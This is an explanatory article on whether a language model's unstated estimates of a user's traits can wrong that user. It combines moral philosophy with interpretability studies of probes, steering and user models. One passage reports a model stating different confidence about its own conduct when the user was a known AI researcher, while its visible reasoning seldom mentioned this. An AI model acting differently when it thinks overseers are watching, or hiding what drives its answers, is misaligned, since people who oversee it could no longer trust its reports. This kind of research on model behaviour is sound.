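# Whether a language model's unspoken inferences about a user can wrong that user

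## What is an unspoken inference about a user?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that continue text. Users' spelling, vocabulary and the problems they bring can unintentionally hint at their age, education and wealth. Experiments have found that a model's internal computations carry estimates of such traits. Sometimes an estimate shows in the reply, as when a chatbot explains gravity to a child in simpler words. An *unspoken inference* is an estimate of a user's trait that is present in the model's computations but that the model does not state.

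The question is whether such an inference can wrong the user, especially when it doesn't affect anything the model says or does. Philosophers have asked a similar question about whether one person can wrong another just by believing something about them. Privacy lawyers have asked whether information a company infers about someone deserves the same protection as information the person provided.

### From conversation to reply

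A language model first splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's list, drawing on the tokens before it, so the list for "flight" can come to reflect a mention of Hawaii three lines earlier. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

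Researchers call the numbers a language model computes between its input and output *activations*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain, which also carries information that is hard to decode. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model with 5,120 activations for every token at each layer. Nobody labels these numbers, and an engineer can't tell from their order which of them, if any, relate to the user.

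To find out whether a trait is readable from activations, researchers collect conversations for which they already know the trait, record the activations, and train a *probe* on them. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the language model. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ)

The x's are the activations, the θ's are the probe's weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights and does not change the language model. If the probe then predicts the trait well for conversations outside its training set, the trait is readable. Chen and colleagues did this for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and held back a fifth of their conversations to test the probes.

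*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that produces words instead of a probability. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in a short text and another copy to rebuild the activation from that text. The descriptions mentioned users' gender or occupation where the conversation gave grounds for inferring them. They also contained made-up details, so the researchers advise reading them for recurring themes.

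Readability means only that an outside instrument can extract information about the trait, and that information may just reflect the user's wording. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in Chen and colleagues' conversations, with no language model involved, predicted the same four traits about as well as the probes had. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model has a *user model*, meaning something in its activations that stands for traits of the person it is talking to. The result does not rule out a user model, however.

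### Dana asks about Hawaii

Chen and colleagues asked their chatbot about transport to Hawaii, and it suggested both direct and connecting flights. They then altered its activations to represent the user as having low socioeconomic status, and the chatbot said that no direct flights were available. In this technique, called *steering*, researchers add a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations and watch whether the behaviour changes. Here the estimate of the user's status led to a false statement, and a traveller who relied on it could have had a worse journey.

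The next case involves no false statement. Dana asks a chatbot how to fly to Hawaii and mentions that she will have to swap some shifts at work. The model's activations encode an estimate that she has a low income. The reply lists direct and connecting flights, and it is word for word what anyone else would get. Nobody runs a probe on the conversation, the chatbot saves no note about Dana, and no advertiser receives a score. The income estimate therefore doesn't show up in the model's *output*, which includes everything that leaves the model: text, actions taken with tools, stored memories, and scores passed to other systems.

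The case comes in three variants:

- The guess is right. Dana does live on a low income, and she might have preferred to keep that to herself.
- The guess is wrong. Dana is a well-paid surgeon, and surgeons swap shifts too.
- The guess is demeaning. The activations mark her as uneducated.

"Guess" is shorthand for the estimate in the activations, and leaves open whether a model can guess or believe anything.

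Dana's complaint would depend on whether the guess is right. If it is right, the complaint would be about privacy, because the system has inferred something true that she did not offer. If it is wrong, she could object to being misjudged on thin evidence. Models do make such mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Their readings suggested a fixation on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, with references to Russian appearing before any plausible cue in the message. Unlike a wrong guess about Dana, that mistake affected the output.

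The complaint about the demeaning guess concerns Dana's standing. Judging someone uneducated ranks her, and the ranking can insult her whether or not she finished school, so this variant leaves Dana's schooling open. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured something close to such a ranking. They compared the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for beginners' sentences to find a direction that tracks the user's expertise. Then they gave three small open models work-related questions with an added line in which the user stated a gender, a race or an income level. Race and gender shifted the expertise score, but the reading level of the answers hardly changed.

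The shifts followed no single stereotype. One model gave higher scores to users described as Black, Hispanic or low-income. Income was the exception to the general pattern because it changed the reading level of the answers. The example of Dana, in which an income estimate has no effect at all, is therefore simpler than the cases found in those models.

### Harm and wrong

To harm people is to set back their interests, such as their health, money, reputation or peace of mind. Wronging them means breaching a duty owed to them in particular. Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In defense of no one*, report the common view that a wrong infringes the victim's rights, and add that some philosophers also count breaches of duties that are owed to a person but don't correspond to a right. A thief usually both harms and wrongs the owner, but in many other cases an act does one without the other.

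Someone who opens a better café across the road from an old one harms the old café's owner, perhaps badly. But a newcomer who competes fairly does not wrong the owner, because no one owed him those customers. Bowen and Goodrich start from a harsher example, in which a person who injures a culpable attacker in justified self-defence harms the attacker but does not wrong him.

Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, borrows an example of a wrong without harm from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home with keys that do not damage the lock. He naps in your bed, wearing a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, and leaves everything clean. He has clearly wronged you, even though you are no worse off.

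The nap matters because the quickest objection to Dana's case is that nothing bad happened to her. That objection needs a premise that Healey takes from the philosopher David Owens and calls the injury hypothesis, which says that an act that wrongs a person does so because it goes against one of her interests. If the premise were true, the sleeper would have wronged nobody. Owens supposes that people have a special interest in its being a wrong to use their things without consent, which could rescue the premise. Healey finds this empty because it gives no independent reason to think that satisfying this interest makes a person's life go better.

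His own suggestion is that interests matter at an earlier stage. People's interests in privacy and in running their own lives entitle them to reject any general rule that would let strangers use their beds. They may therefore expect others to stay out, and anyone who violates that expectation wrongs them even when it leaves them no worse off. For Dana, the question is whether she may expect others not to work out her income, or not to rank her, even when doing so has no consequences. The comparison is limited, though, because the sleeper did something when he walked through a door, and it is disputed whether an estimate inside a model is something that anyone does to Dana.

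Seeing a model's estimates about oneself can do real, if small, harm. Chen and colleagues let 19 people use a chatbot that displayed the model's estimates about them, and five described seeing those estimates as uncomfortable. One woman said she had been a little offended by how it feels "to not be understood". These harms came from looking at the display. Dana sees no estimates about herself, so if anyone has wronged her, they have done so without harming her.

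An act can also be wrong without wronging anybody. Bowen and Goodrich imagine an official, Alma, who uses up resources that she ought to conserve. As a result, people several centuries later have much poorer lives, though still worth living. Her choice also affects who is born, so these people would never have existed if she had chosen otherwise. Bowen and Goodrich argue that she acts impermissibly but wrongs none of them. Similarly, someone could hold that companies ought not to build systems that assess their users, and still deny that Dana has a complaint of her own, which is the question here.

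### Three senses of "without output"

"Without output" might mean only that the model never states the inference. This is a weak condition, because an unstated estimate can still shape the whole reply. The steered chatbot asserted that there were no direct flights, and a user could not have told from this that it was relying on an estimate of her income. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Claude models who the user was through an e-mail address and a short memory file. When the user was a well-known AI researcher, the model reported less confidence that it would act as it had just said it would, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Across the main experiments, its visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials. The experimenters supplied the identity, so the model did not need to infer it, but the result suggests that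 information about a user can affect a model's answers even when the model doesn't mention it.

A stricter meaning is that the inference does not change *this reply*. Dana's case meets that condition by stipulation. In a real conversation like hers, researchers could test it by steering the model's activations until they marked the user as rich, keeping everything else fixed, and comparing the two replies. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a fair test would have the model pick the most likely word every time, as Chen and colleagues did. Even if the replies are identical, the probabilities behind them may differ slightly.

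Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to the model Gemma-3. The applications in each pair were alike in everything relevant to credit, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Approval rates did not differ between the two groups, and neither did the margin by which the model favored approval. Inside the model, however, the average gap between the two sets of activations kept growing until just before the final layer.

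The strictest condition is that the inference would not change *any reply*, whatever Dana went on to ask. The mortgage model fails this condition. When Tripathy and Buckmann magnified the gap and added it back at a sensitive middle layer, nearly all the decisions they were targeting flipped, though steering the opposite way did little. That experiment changed the model's internals directly, which a conversation would not do, but they also had a second language model reword the prompt repeatedly, and it found wordings that made the mortgage model disfavor applicants with Black-associated names. The racial information had no effect on the ordinary applications, but it could still affect decisions under other prompts.

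Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, came closer to finding a representation that has no effect on a model's output. In some of Mistral-7B's activations, the differences between demographic groups resembled the differences in those groups' real survey answers. Yet when Robbani swapped the entire identity stated in the prompt, the model's predicted answers moved by less than 2% of their error. That effect is small but not zero, and the finding concerns one kind of task. No finite set of tests could show that an inference would never affect a reply, because that claim covers every conversation that might follow.

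Imagining such a case is still useful. If the estimate doesn't affect this reply but could affect later ones, Dana may be at risk, since she might ask the same chatbot about a loan next week. If the estimate could never affect any reply, that risk is gone, and any complaint she still has must be about the inference itself or the people responsible for it.

### Three possible answers

On one view, only conduct can wrong a person, so Dana has no complaint until someone or something treats her differently. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, deny that one person's belief about another can by itself wrong that person. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), an engineering study of how models represent race and ethnicity, similarly concludes that having such representations is not inherently a problem and that bias arises from how a model uses them.

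The opposing answer is that the inference itself can wrong the person it is about. Some philosophers say this about beliefs. According to *How can beliefs wrong* (2020), a man who thinks others inferior because of their race or sex insults them even if he respects all their rights and they never learn his opinion. This reasoning applies best to the demeaning guess about Dana and least to the correct guess about her income, which implies nothing about her worth. To apply it to either, one would have to show that a model's estimate is enough like a belief and that someone holds it.

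The remaining answer is that the wrong lies in building or running a system that makes such inferences. Someone who thinks that only conduct can wrong a person could accept this, because designing and releasing a product are conduct, and the answer does not require the model to believe anything. The duty might be to disclose the inferences. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) cites an argument that showing people the user model is an ethical need, since it may contain protected traits that they would want to know about or adjust. A company that hid the estimate of Dana's income from her would then be failing her even if the estimate was correct.

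## What have researchers found inside models about their users?

Dana's chatbot is imaginary, but several research groups have looked in the activations of real models for estimates like the one about her income. In 2024, researchers usually tested whether a probe could recover traits they had assigned to users. By 2026, some groups were trying to recover what the model assumes about a user, whether or not it is true. The change matters for Dana because any complaint she has about being misjudged would be about the model's estimate of her income, not her actual income.

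### How a probe reads and steering writes

Suppose a model used two numbers per token instead of thousands, and that at the end of Dana's message they are 3 and 1. A probe for "low income" has the weights 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum, or score, is:

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

The function σ, written out in full, gives the probability:

σ(2.6) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.6)) ≈ 0.93

So the probe gives a probability of about 93% that Dana has a low income. A score of 0 would give 50%, and a negative score would give less.

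The two weights also define an arrow from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), and the score measures how far the activation extends along it. An activation of (4, −3) contains larger numbers than Dana's but scores 0 because it is at right angles to the arrow. This is why researchers speak of a trait's *direction* and call such a probe linear.

To set the weights, a training program has the probe compute a probability for each of many conversations whose labels the researchers know, and after each one it shifts every weight slightly to bring the probability closer to the label. Because a probe takes thousands of activations as input but has only a few thousand conversations to learn from, it can also learn patterns that occur only by chance in its training set, so Chen and colleagues penalised large weights. For a trait with several values, they trained a separate probe for each value at every layer, such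 as one that distinguishes "child" from everyone else.

Steering adds a multiple of the same arrow to the activation. Subtracting four times (0.6, 0.8) from (3, 1) leaves (0.6, −2.2), which scores −1.4, or a probability of about 20%. If the model's reply then changes in the expected way, the direction has some influence on the model's behaviour, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish.

### Role-played users

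Chen and colleagues could not find a suitable collection of chatbot conversations that recorded users' traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate 13,900 conversations. A typical instruction gave the imaginary user's gender and asked for a conversation that reflected it. As a check, they had GPT-4, a stronger model, classify the users from the finished conversations. Its labels matched the intended ones in 88% of the age conversations, 93% of the gender conversations and 95% of the socioeconomic status conversations. It could not reliably classify a user's education unless the user stated it.

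They then trained two sets of probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B. The *reading probes* used activations from the end of an added sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", which pushes the model towards working out an answer. The *control probes* used activations from the end of the user's last message, just before the model replies. The reading probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but *How High Is 0.6?* found that wording alone predicts these labels almost as well.

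For the steering test, the researchers wrote 30 questions per trait whose answers might depend on that trait. They generated two replies to each question, steering the model towards contrasting users, such as one with a college education and one with little schooling. They then had GPT-4 match the replies to the users, which random guessing would get right half the time.

| Trait | Reading probe: accuracy | Control probe: accuracy | Steering success with reading probe | Steering success with control probe |
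|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Some of the changes were stylistic. When the researchers steered towards little schooling, the chatbot described DNA as a special book of instructions, and when they steered towards a college education, it wrote about transcription and translation. It also suggested more expensive cars and New York apartments as they steered harder towards high status. Other changes were factual, like the false statement about flights to Hawaii. The user in that question lives in Los Angeles, which has plenty of direct flights there.

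The success rates show that GPT-4 could tell the two steered replies apart. The researchers chose a steering strength that had worked on a few trial questions, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary conversation moves the activations that far.

The table also shows that the more accurate probe was worse for steering. Chen and colleagues suggest that moving an activation along the reading probe's direction takes it outside the range that real conversations produce. So a direction that detects a trait well may not be the main one through which the trait affects the reply.

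The researchers also compared the probes with asking the chatbot directly. When the user asked it to guess their gender, it declined in 88% of conversations. The researchers then applied the model's final word-choosing step to the activations at earlier layers, which shows what the model would have written had the calculation stopped there. In the example they give, the correct gender appeared in the middle layers, but the last two layers replaced it with the start of a refusal. As in Dana's case, the estimate was present and the model did not state it. But this user had asked for a guess, whereas Dana never raises the subject of her income.

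The researchers tested their gender probes, without retraining, on five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. Averaged over men and women, the reading probe scored 0.85 and the control probe scored 0.70. (In their small user study, the readings were right 78% of the time after six turns.) The 0.85 describes what is readable once the text has raised the question of gender. The 0.70 is a better guide for someone like Dana, because the control probe reads the activations from which the model starts its reply.

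### Stereotypes without a stated trait

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) criticized the role-played data because a language model told to write like a woman will probably draw on stereotypes about women, and a probe trained on the result may learn those stereotypes. They trained their own probes only on short introductions. In some, the user stated a trait, such as "I am a 16-year-old". Others stated none, so that the probe could also output "no information".

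They then simulated users who said nothing about themselves but asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that social stereotypes link to a group. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian items, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 model classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. On Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

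When asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, but indirect requests sometimes revealed the assumption. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, when asked for a story about the user at a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. So if a model doesn't mention a trait, that is poor evidence that its activations contain no estimate of it.

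Even when simulated users stated their gender, the probe on Llama got it wrong up to 38.6% of the time if they then discussed hobbies associated with a different gender.

### From the user's traits to the model's assumptions

Researchers supplied the labels for all of these probes, which is a problem when the model is wrong about the user. In the variant where Dana is a surgeon but the model has classified her as poor, a probe trained on people's true incomes would learn to output "high income" for activations like hers. If it output "low income" instead, the researchers would count that as an error, even though it matched the model's estimate.

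Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce addressed this in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* by defining a different target, the *revealed belief*. This is a trait that the model's later answers show it assumes the user has. For example, a user might mention the Eiffel Tower and then ask for the exchange rate with the dollar. If the model gives the rate for the euro, it has treated the user as living in the eurozone.

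The researchers elicit a revealed belief by adding a follow-up question whose answer depends on the trait, such as "Where can I renew my driver's license?" for nationality. They have the model answer several times, and a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which nationality each answer assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. They shuffle the options, repeat the judgement and average the resulting probabilities. In Dana's case, they could add a question about where to rent an apartment to a copy of her conversation and look at the prices in the answers, which Dana would never see.

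They then trained a *decoder*, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Each training example paired a background instruction that gave away one of 80 traits, such as how often the user exercises, with a user's question to which the trait was relevant, such as how many calories to eat. The researchers kept an example only if the model's replies assumed the intended trait, and did so more strongly than without the instruction. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, about 79,000 of 399,000 examples passed.

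The decoder began as a copy of the model under study. Its input was a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question in ordinary English, such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is. The researchers replaced the placeholders' activations with activations recorded from the original model, and trained the decoder to give the answer that the original model's behaviour had revealed. They used only activations from the user's question, so that the decoder could not read the trait off the background instruction. A probe handles only the trait it was trained on, but people can ask a decoder about new ones. This decoder often did well on the six traits that the researchers had kept out of its training.

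The harder test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations with a survey of each participant. The decoder's answers matched participants' true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. They matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, so the activations were a better guide to the model's assumption than to the person's gender. The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on participants' true gender did.

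That result covers one trait in one model, and only selected conversations. The researchers asked the model to write a Wikipedia information box and an obituary for the user, and kept only the conversations in which both implied the same gender. Other requests failed. For example, when they asked for a story about the user, Llama made the main character a woman almost every time, whatever the conversation had been about. A follow-up question can therefore produce the assumption it was meant to uncover. The researchers found no requests that avoided this problem for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, or for traits other than gender.

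Choi and colleagues also used the decoder to steer the model. They changed the recorded activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer about the user, then put the altered activations back into the model. When the decoder read only a middle layer, its answer switched but the model's behaviour changed much less, so someone who watched only the decoder could have wrongly thought that the model had been corrected. The answer and the behaviour usually both changed when the decoder read every layer.

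As an independent check, they looked for individual neurons (single activations inside a layer) that influenced the model's assumption about a user's country. They found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Increasing these activations changed the model's answers, and the decoder's readings changed to match, though it had not been trained on such changes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that, in the same Llama model, rescaling a single neuron could switch the top answer from a state's capital to the state itself in most test questions, which supports the idea that a few neurons can have this much influence.

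### A teacher and a student

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, combined reading and steering in one tool. They first gave a model a conversation and then a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether the person's income is low, middle or high. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer and averaged over different wordings and orders of the options, since models tend to favour options in particular positions.

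They then ran two identical copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, reads the conversation. The other, the student, receives only the multiple-choice question, so on its own it knows nothing about the user. Two small sets of weights connect them. The read map, A, compresses the teacher's activations into a list of 128 numbers, which the researchers call the user vector. In Llama-3.1-8B that is a reduction from 4,096. The write map, B, expands the user vector again and adds the result to the student's activations:

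v = A × (teacher's activations)

student's new activations = student's old activations + B × v

Training changes only A and B. It reduces the gap between the student's answers and the ones that the model gave after reading the conversation, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the model's probability for an option, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose the model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to low, middle and high income, while the student, with no information about the user, gives a third to each. Then D is about 0.20. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The student has no access to the conversation, so anything it predicts correctly about that particular user must have come through the 128 numbers.

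The researchers did this for 13 attributes. Five were social: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight concerned how the person dealt with the chatbot: trust in AI, tolerance for its errors, style of interaction, intent, complexity of reasoning, interest in the truth, emotional state and preferred kind of evidence. The model's own answers served as the target, so nobody had to label the users.

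Those answers are forced guesses, however. The income question had no "can't tell" option, so the model had to divide its probability among low, middle and high even for someone who had revealed nothing. An even split could express uncertainty, but the researchers trained their probes on whichever option had the highest probability. They acknowledge that the answers may depend on how they asked. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, inferred the model's assumption from how it handled other requests.

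Holmov and colleagues tested reading by training linear probes to predict the model's answers from the user vector. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, counts both missed cases and false alarms, and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. On Llama the probes scored 0.67, compared with 0.70 for probes on the full activations and 0.32 for probes on random numbers, so the compressed vector kept most of what a linear probe could read about the user.

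To steer the model, they subtracted the average user vector for one group from the average for another, say men from women, and used the write map to add the difference to the model's activations. This flipped Llama's answer about the user in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for a direction computed from the raw activations and 13% for a random vector of the same size. The advantage was smaller in Qwen3-8B (51%, 38% and 27%) and OLMo-3-7B (44%, 21% and 15%). Most of these tests used the same kind of multiple-choice question as the training, though the researchers also show examples in which steering changed a story's main character or a film recommendation.

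The steering was not very precise. When the researchers steered one attribute in Llama, the model's answers about the other twelve flipped 37% of the time on average. Steering a user's gender could therefore also change the model's answer about their income. This makes it harder to say that a model holds a separate estimate of Dana's income that someone could adjust without changing its other estimates about her.

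In steering experiments, researchers choose how strongly to change a model's activations. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied how far a conversation itself moves the activations. They compared pairs of dialogues on the same topics. One dialogue in each pair contained cues associated with a group, such as foods, hobbies or cultural references, and the other contained neutral substitutes. Both ended with a request for five films. The researchers measured the difference between the two dialogues' activations, at the layers that carried the cue's effect, and compared it with the difference between the two lists of films.

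Differences in the models' activations and changes in their film recommendations often rose together, with a correlation as high as 0.87. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with white users changed them in none. Where the recommendations did not change, the correlation was weak. When a dialogue contained two kinds of cue, such as race and age, the differences in activations roughly added up, but the recommended films changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate effects. A larger internal difference therefore did not always bring a matching change in the output.

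### Default users and real ones

In all three of Holmov and colleagues' models, the user vectors for different people pointed in nearly the same direction. When the researchers applied their probes to the average vector, they got a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, neutral emotions and good intentions. Only the good intentions came with high confidence, at 0.98. The researchers call this the default user and note that their choice of conversations probably shaped it. If a model marks Dana as middle-income by default, and not because of anything she said, it is debatable whether the model has inferred anything about her.

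They also tested whether probes trained on stated traits would work on conversations in which people don't state those traits. Using an approach similar to that of Neplenbroek and colleagues, they put sentences such as "I don't have much money" in front of unrelated requests and trained probes on the activations. On Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on new requests with the same kind of sentence but only 0.43 on ordinary conversations, where chance is about 0.34. The other two models showed almost the same drop. Probes trained on ordinary conversations did much better when tested on stated traits, scoring 0.72.

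The researchers conclude that stating a trait can leave a different pattern in the activations than one that builds up over a conversation. That is plausible, but the labels differed as well as the conversations. The artificial examples were labeled with the trait the user had stated, while the ordinary ones were labeled with the model's own forced guess. The ordinary examples were also not very typical, since about 31,000 of their 58,000 texts were prompts designed to get a model to misbehave. Still, a score near 0.99 on stated traits is clearly weak evidence of how well a probe would detect traits in a conversation like Dana's, in which she mentions only her shifts.

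Real users' traits have proved much harder to read than those of invented users. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on PRISM and on a second collection of some 26,500 real conversations to predict the traits that participants had reported. The probes beat simple baselines in some of the later layers, but their best macro-F1 scores were only around 0.40, or around 0.70 when choosing between two equally common groups. The researchers also asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven traits from the PRISM conversations. For only two of them, gender and English proficiency, did it do better than always naming the most common group.

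These scores measure success at identifying the person, while the higher scores from Holmov and colleagues measure success at predicting the model's own answers, so the two are compatible. The studies used different traits and data, but the PRISM results of Choi and colleagues point the same way. An estimate like the one about Dana may be fairly easy to read and still be wrong about her. If so, the early accuracy figures would lead us to expect too few complaints about being misjudged and too many about a model working out a private truth.

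Using the model's own answers as the target makes an inference harder to find if no question could bring it out. Both the decoder and the user vector depend on some question that brings the model's assumption into an answer. Without one, there would be no revealed belief, and neither method would learn to detect the estimate. A probe trained on people's true incomes might still pick up something in the activations, but nothing in the model's behaviour would show whether this was an estimate of the user's income or only a trace of the words she had typed.

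## Does a successful probe show that the model believes something about the user?

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about a user, but this isn't enough to show that the model believes anything about the user. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) illustrates the difference with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without representing it. A state can correlate closely with a fact without standing for that fact in anything the system does. So even if someone trains a probe to read "low income" from the activations for Dana's message, the model may still not take Dana to have a low income. The activations might only preserve the fact that she typed the word "shifts", in which case the model has not misjudged her or ranked her.

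### Floors and ceilings

*How High Is 0.6?* proposes comparing a probe's score with two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a simple description of the input allows, with no language model involved. The *ceiling* is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and only within it can a probe show that the model has added something, through its training or its calculations. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe covers:

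normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means that the probe did no better than the simple description, and a negative score means that it did worse.

For Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations, the simple description consisted of weighted counts of words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters. A classifier trained on these counts set the floor. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader could identify the imaginary users, so the analysis set the ceiling to 1. If the true ceiling is lower, a positive normalised score comes out too low. A better text classifier might also raise the floor, which would mean the current score is too high.

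| Trait | Floor | Reading probe | Control probe | Normalised score, reading probe | Normalised score, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

For gender, the normalised score is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25 from the rounded figures and 0.27 from the unrounded ones. The normalised scores are unstable because the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy is so small, even though the gender score looks like a modest success. For age, the gap is about 0.02, so a control probe two points below the floor gets −0.78. The plain accuracies are easier to interpret. Every reading probe is within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe is below the floor.

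The text classifier did about as well with only the user's side of the conversation, so the cues were in what the imaginary users wrote. Some of those cues had little to do with the trait. When the classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy fell to 0.90 for socioeconomic status, 0.88 for age and 0.76 for gender. It had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes these imaginary users, and a probe trained on the same conversations could have learned that too.

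So the published accuracies are not evidence for or against LLaMa2Chat having inferred anything about its users. A program with no knowledge of people does equally well from wording alone. These conversations were produced under instructions to make the trait show, and with a baseline of 0.98, even a model with a detailed picture of its user could hardly have scored higher. This does not affect the steering results, which concern how the replies change when researchers change the activations.

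Some probes do outperform classifiers that use only the text. Other researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using only comparisons of numbers, and tested them on statements about Spanish–English translations. The wording of the number statements could not have helped with Spanish vocabulary. The probes scored 0.97, while a text classifier trained in the same way scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

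A similar test for user traits would need conversations that do not give the trait away. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) comes closer, using chat histories from 1,057 people and a filter meant to remove what they had disclosed about themselves. To test whether a language model's guesses about these people drew on the context or only on surface associations, the researchers compared it with a classifier that used word counts, topics and sentiment. Even if a model beat that classifier, the result would show only what the model can infer when asked to guess, whereas nobody asks Dana's chatbot about her income.

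### Topics instead of traits

If models routinely inferred who their users were, people from different groups should get different advice. In their study of conversation topics, Neplenbroek and colleagues checked whether people do get different advice, and whether inferred traits are the reason. They used PRISM, which has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and 26,521 English conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, by 1,220 people in India and the United States. Most of the Community Alignment conversations started from a prepared opening line.

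The researchers added questions about salaries, medical care, legal matters, government benefits and politics to each conversation, 50 on each topic. Where groups differed significantly in the salary a model recommended, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. The gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000, so something in the conversations was changing the advice, but group membership accounted for little of the change.

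The models were also poor at identifying the groups, as the low probe scores had suggested. Kimi K2.6's guesses scored 59 out of 100 for gender, where always naming the most common group would have scored 50. Its guesses scored 70 against 59 for English proficiency, but only 33 against 60 for education. It never guessed that a user was 55 or older.

The topic of conversation did predict the advice. Gemma recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job hunting. When two users had discussed the same topic, its recommendations for them differed by about $1,483 if they belonged to the same group and $1,508 if they did not. When they had discussed different topics, the figures were $1,677 and $1,681. Topics are partly proxies for groups. For example, younger people talk more about job hunting. When the researchers included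 topics in their statistical model, the influence of the traits fell by about 15%. They conclude that inferred demographics are probably not the main reason advice differs.

This is a good reason not to infer a user model from a difference in replies. If Dana later asked what salary to request and got a low figure, her mention of shifts might have lowered it without the model estimating her income. But the study compared the advice with what participants had reported about themselves, and neither collection recorded income. Talk of luxury travel might still raise the recommended salary *because* the model assumes, rightly or wrongly, that the user is rich. To rule that out, researchers would also have to measure what the model assumes about each user.

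### Tests for an internal state

A language model trained to predict the next word might keep track of what is true because doing so helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make this point in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, replying to some critics who think there is nothing to measure because a model only predicts the next word. They say this objection confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and humans came to track the truth about many things because it helped them do so. A model could also keep track of who is writing, since a surgeon and a schoolchild continue a sentence differently.

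Whether a model does this is then a matter for experiment, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should be expected to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it fits logically with related states and survives rewording.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects.
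- **Use:** the model tends to rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when working out what to write.

Each standard for deciding whether a probe has found a belief is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. Earlier researchers had trained probes only for accuracy, on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the probes scored well. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were detecting something that merely coincided with truth in the original set. Coherence alone is not enough either, because a probe that tracked whether most Westerners believe a statement could give consistent answers without tracking whether the statement is true.

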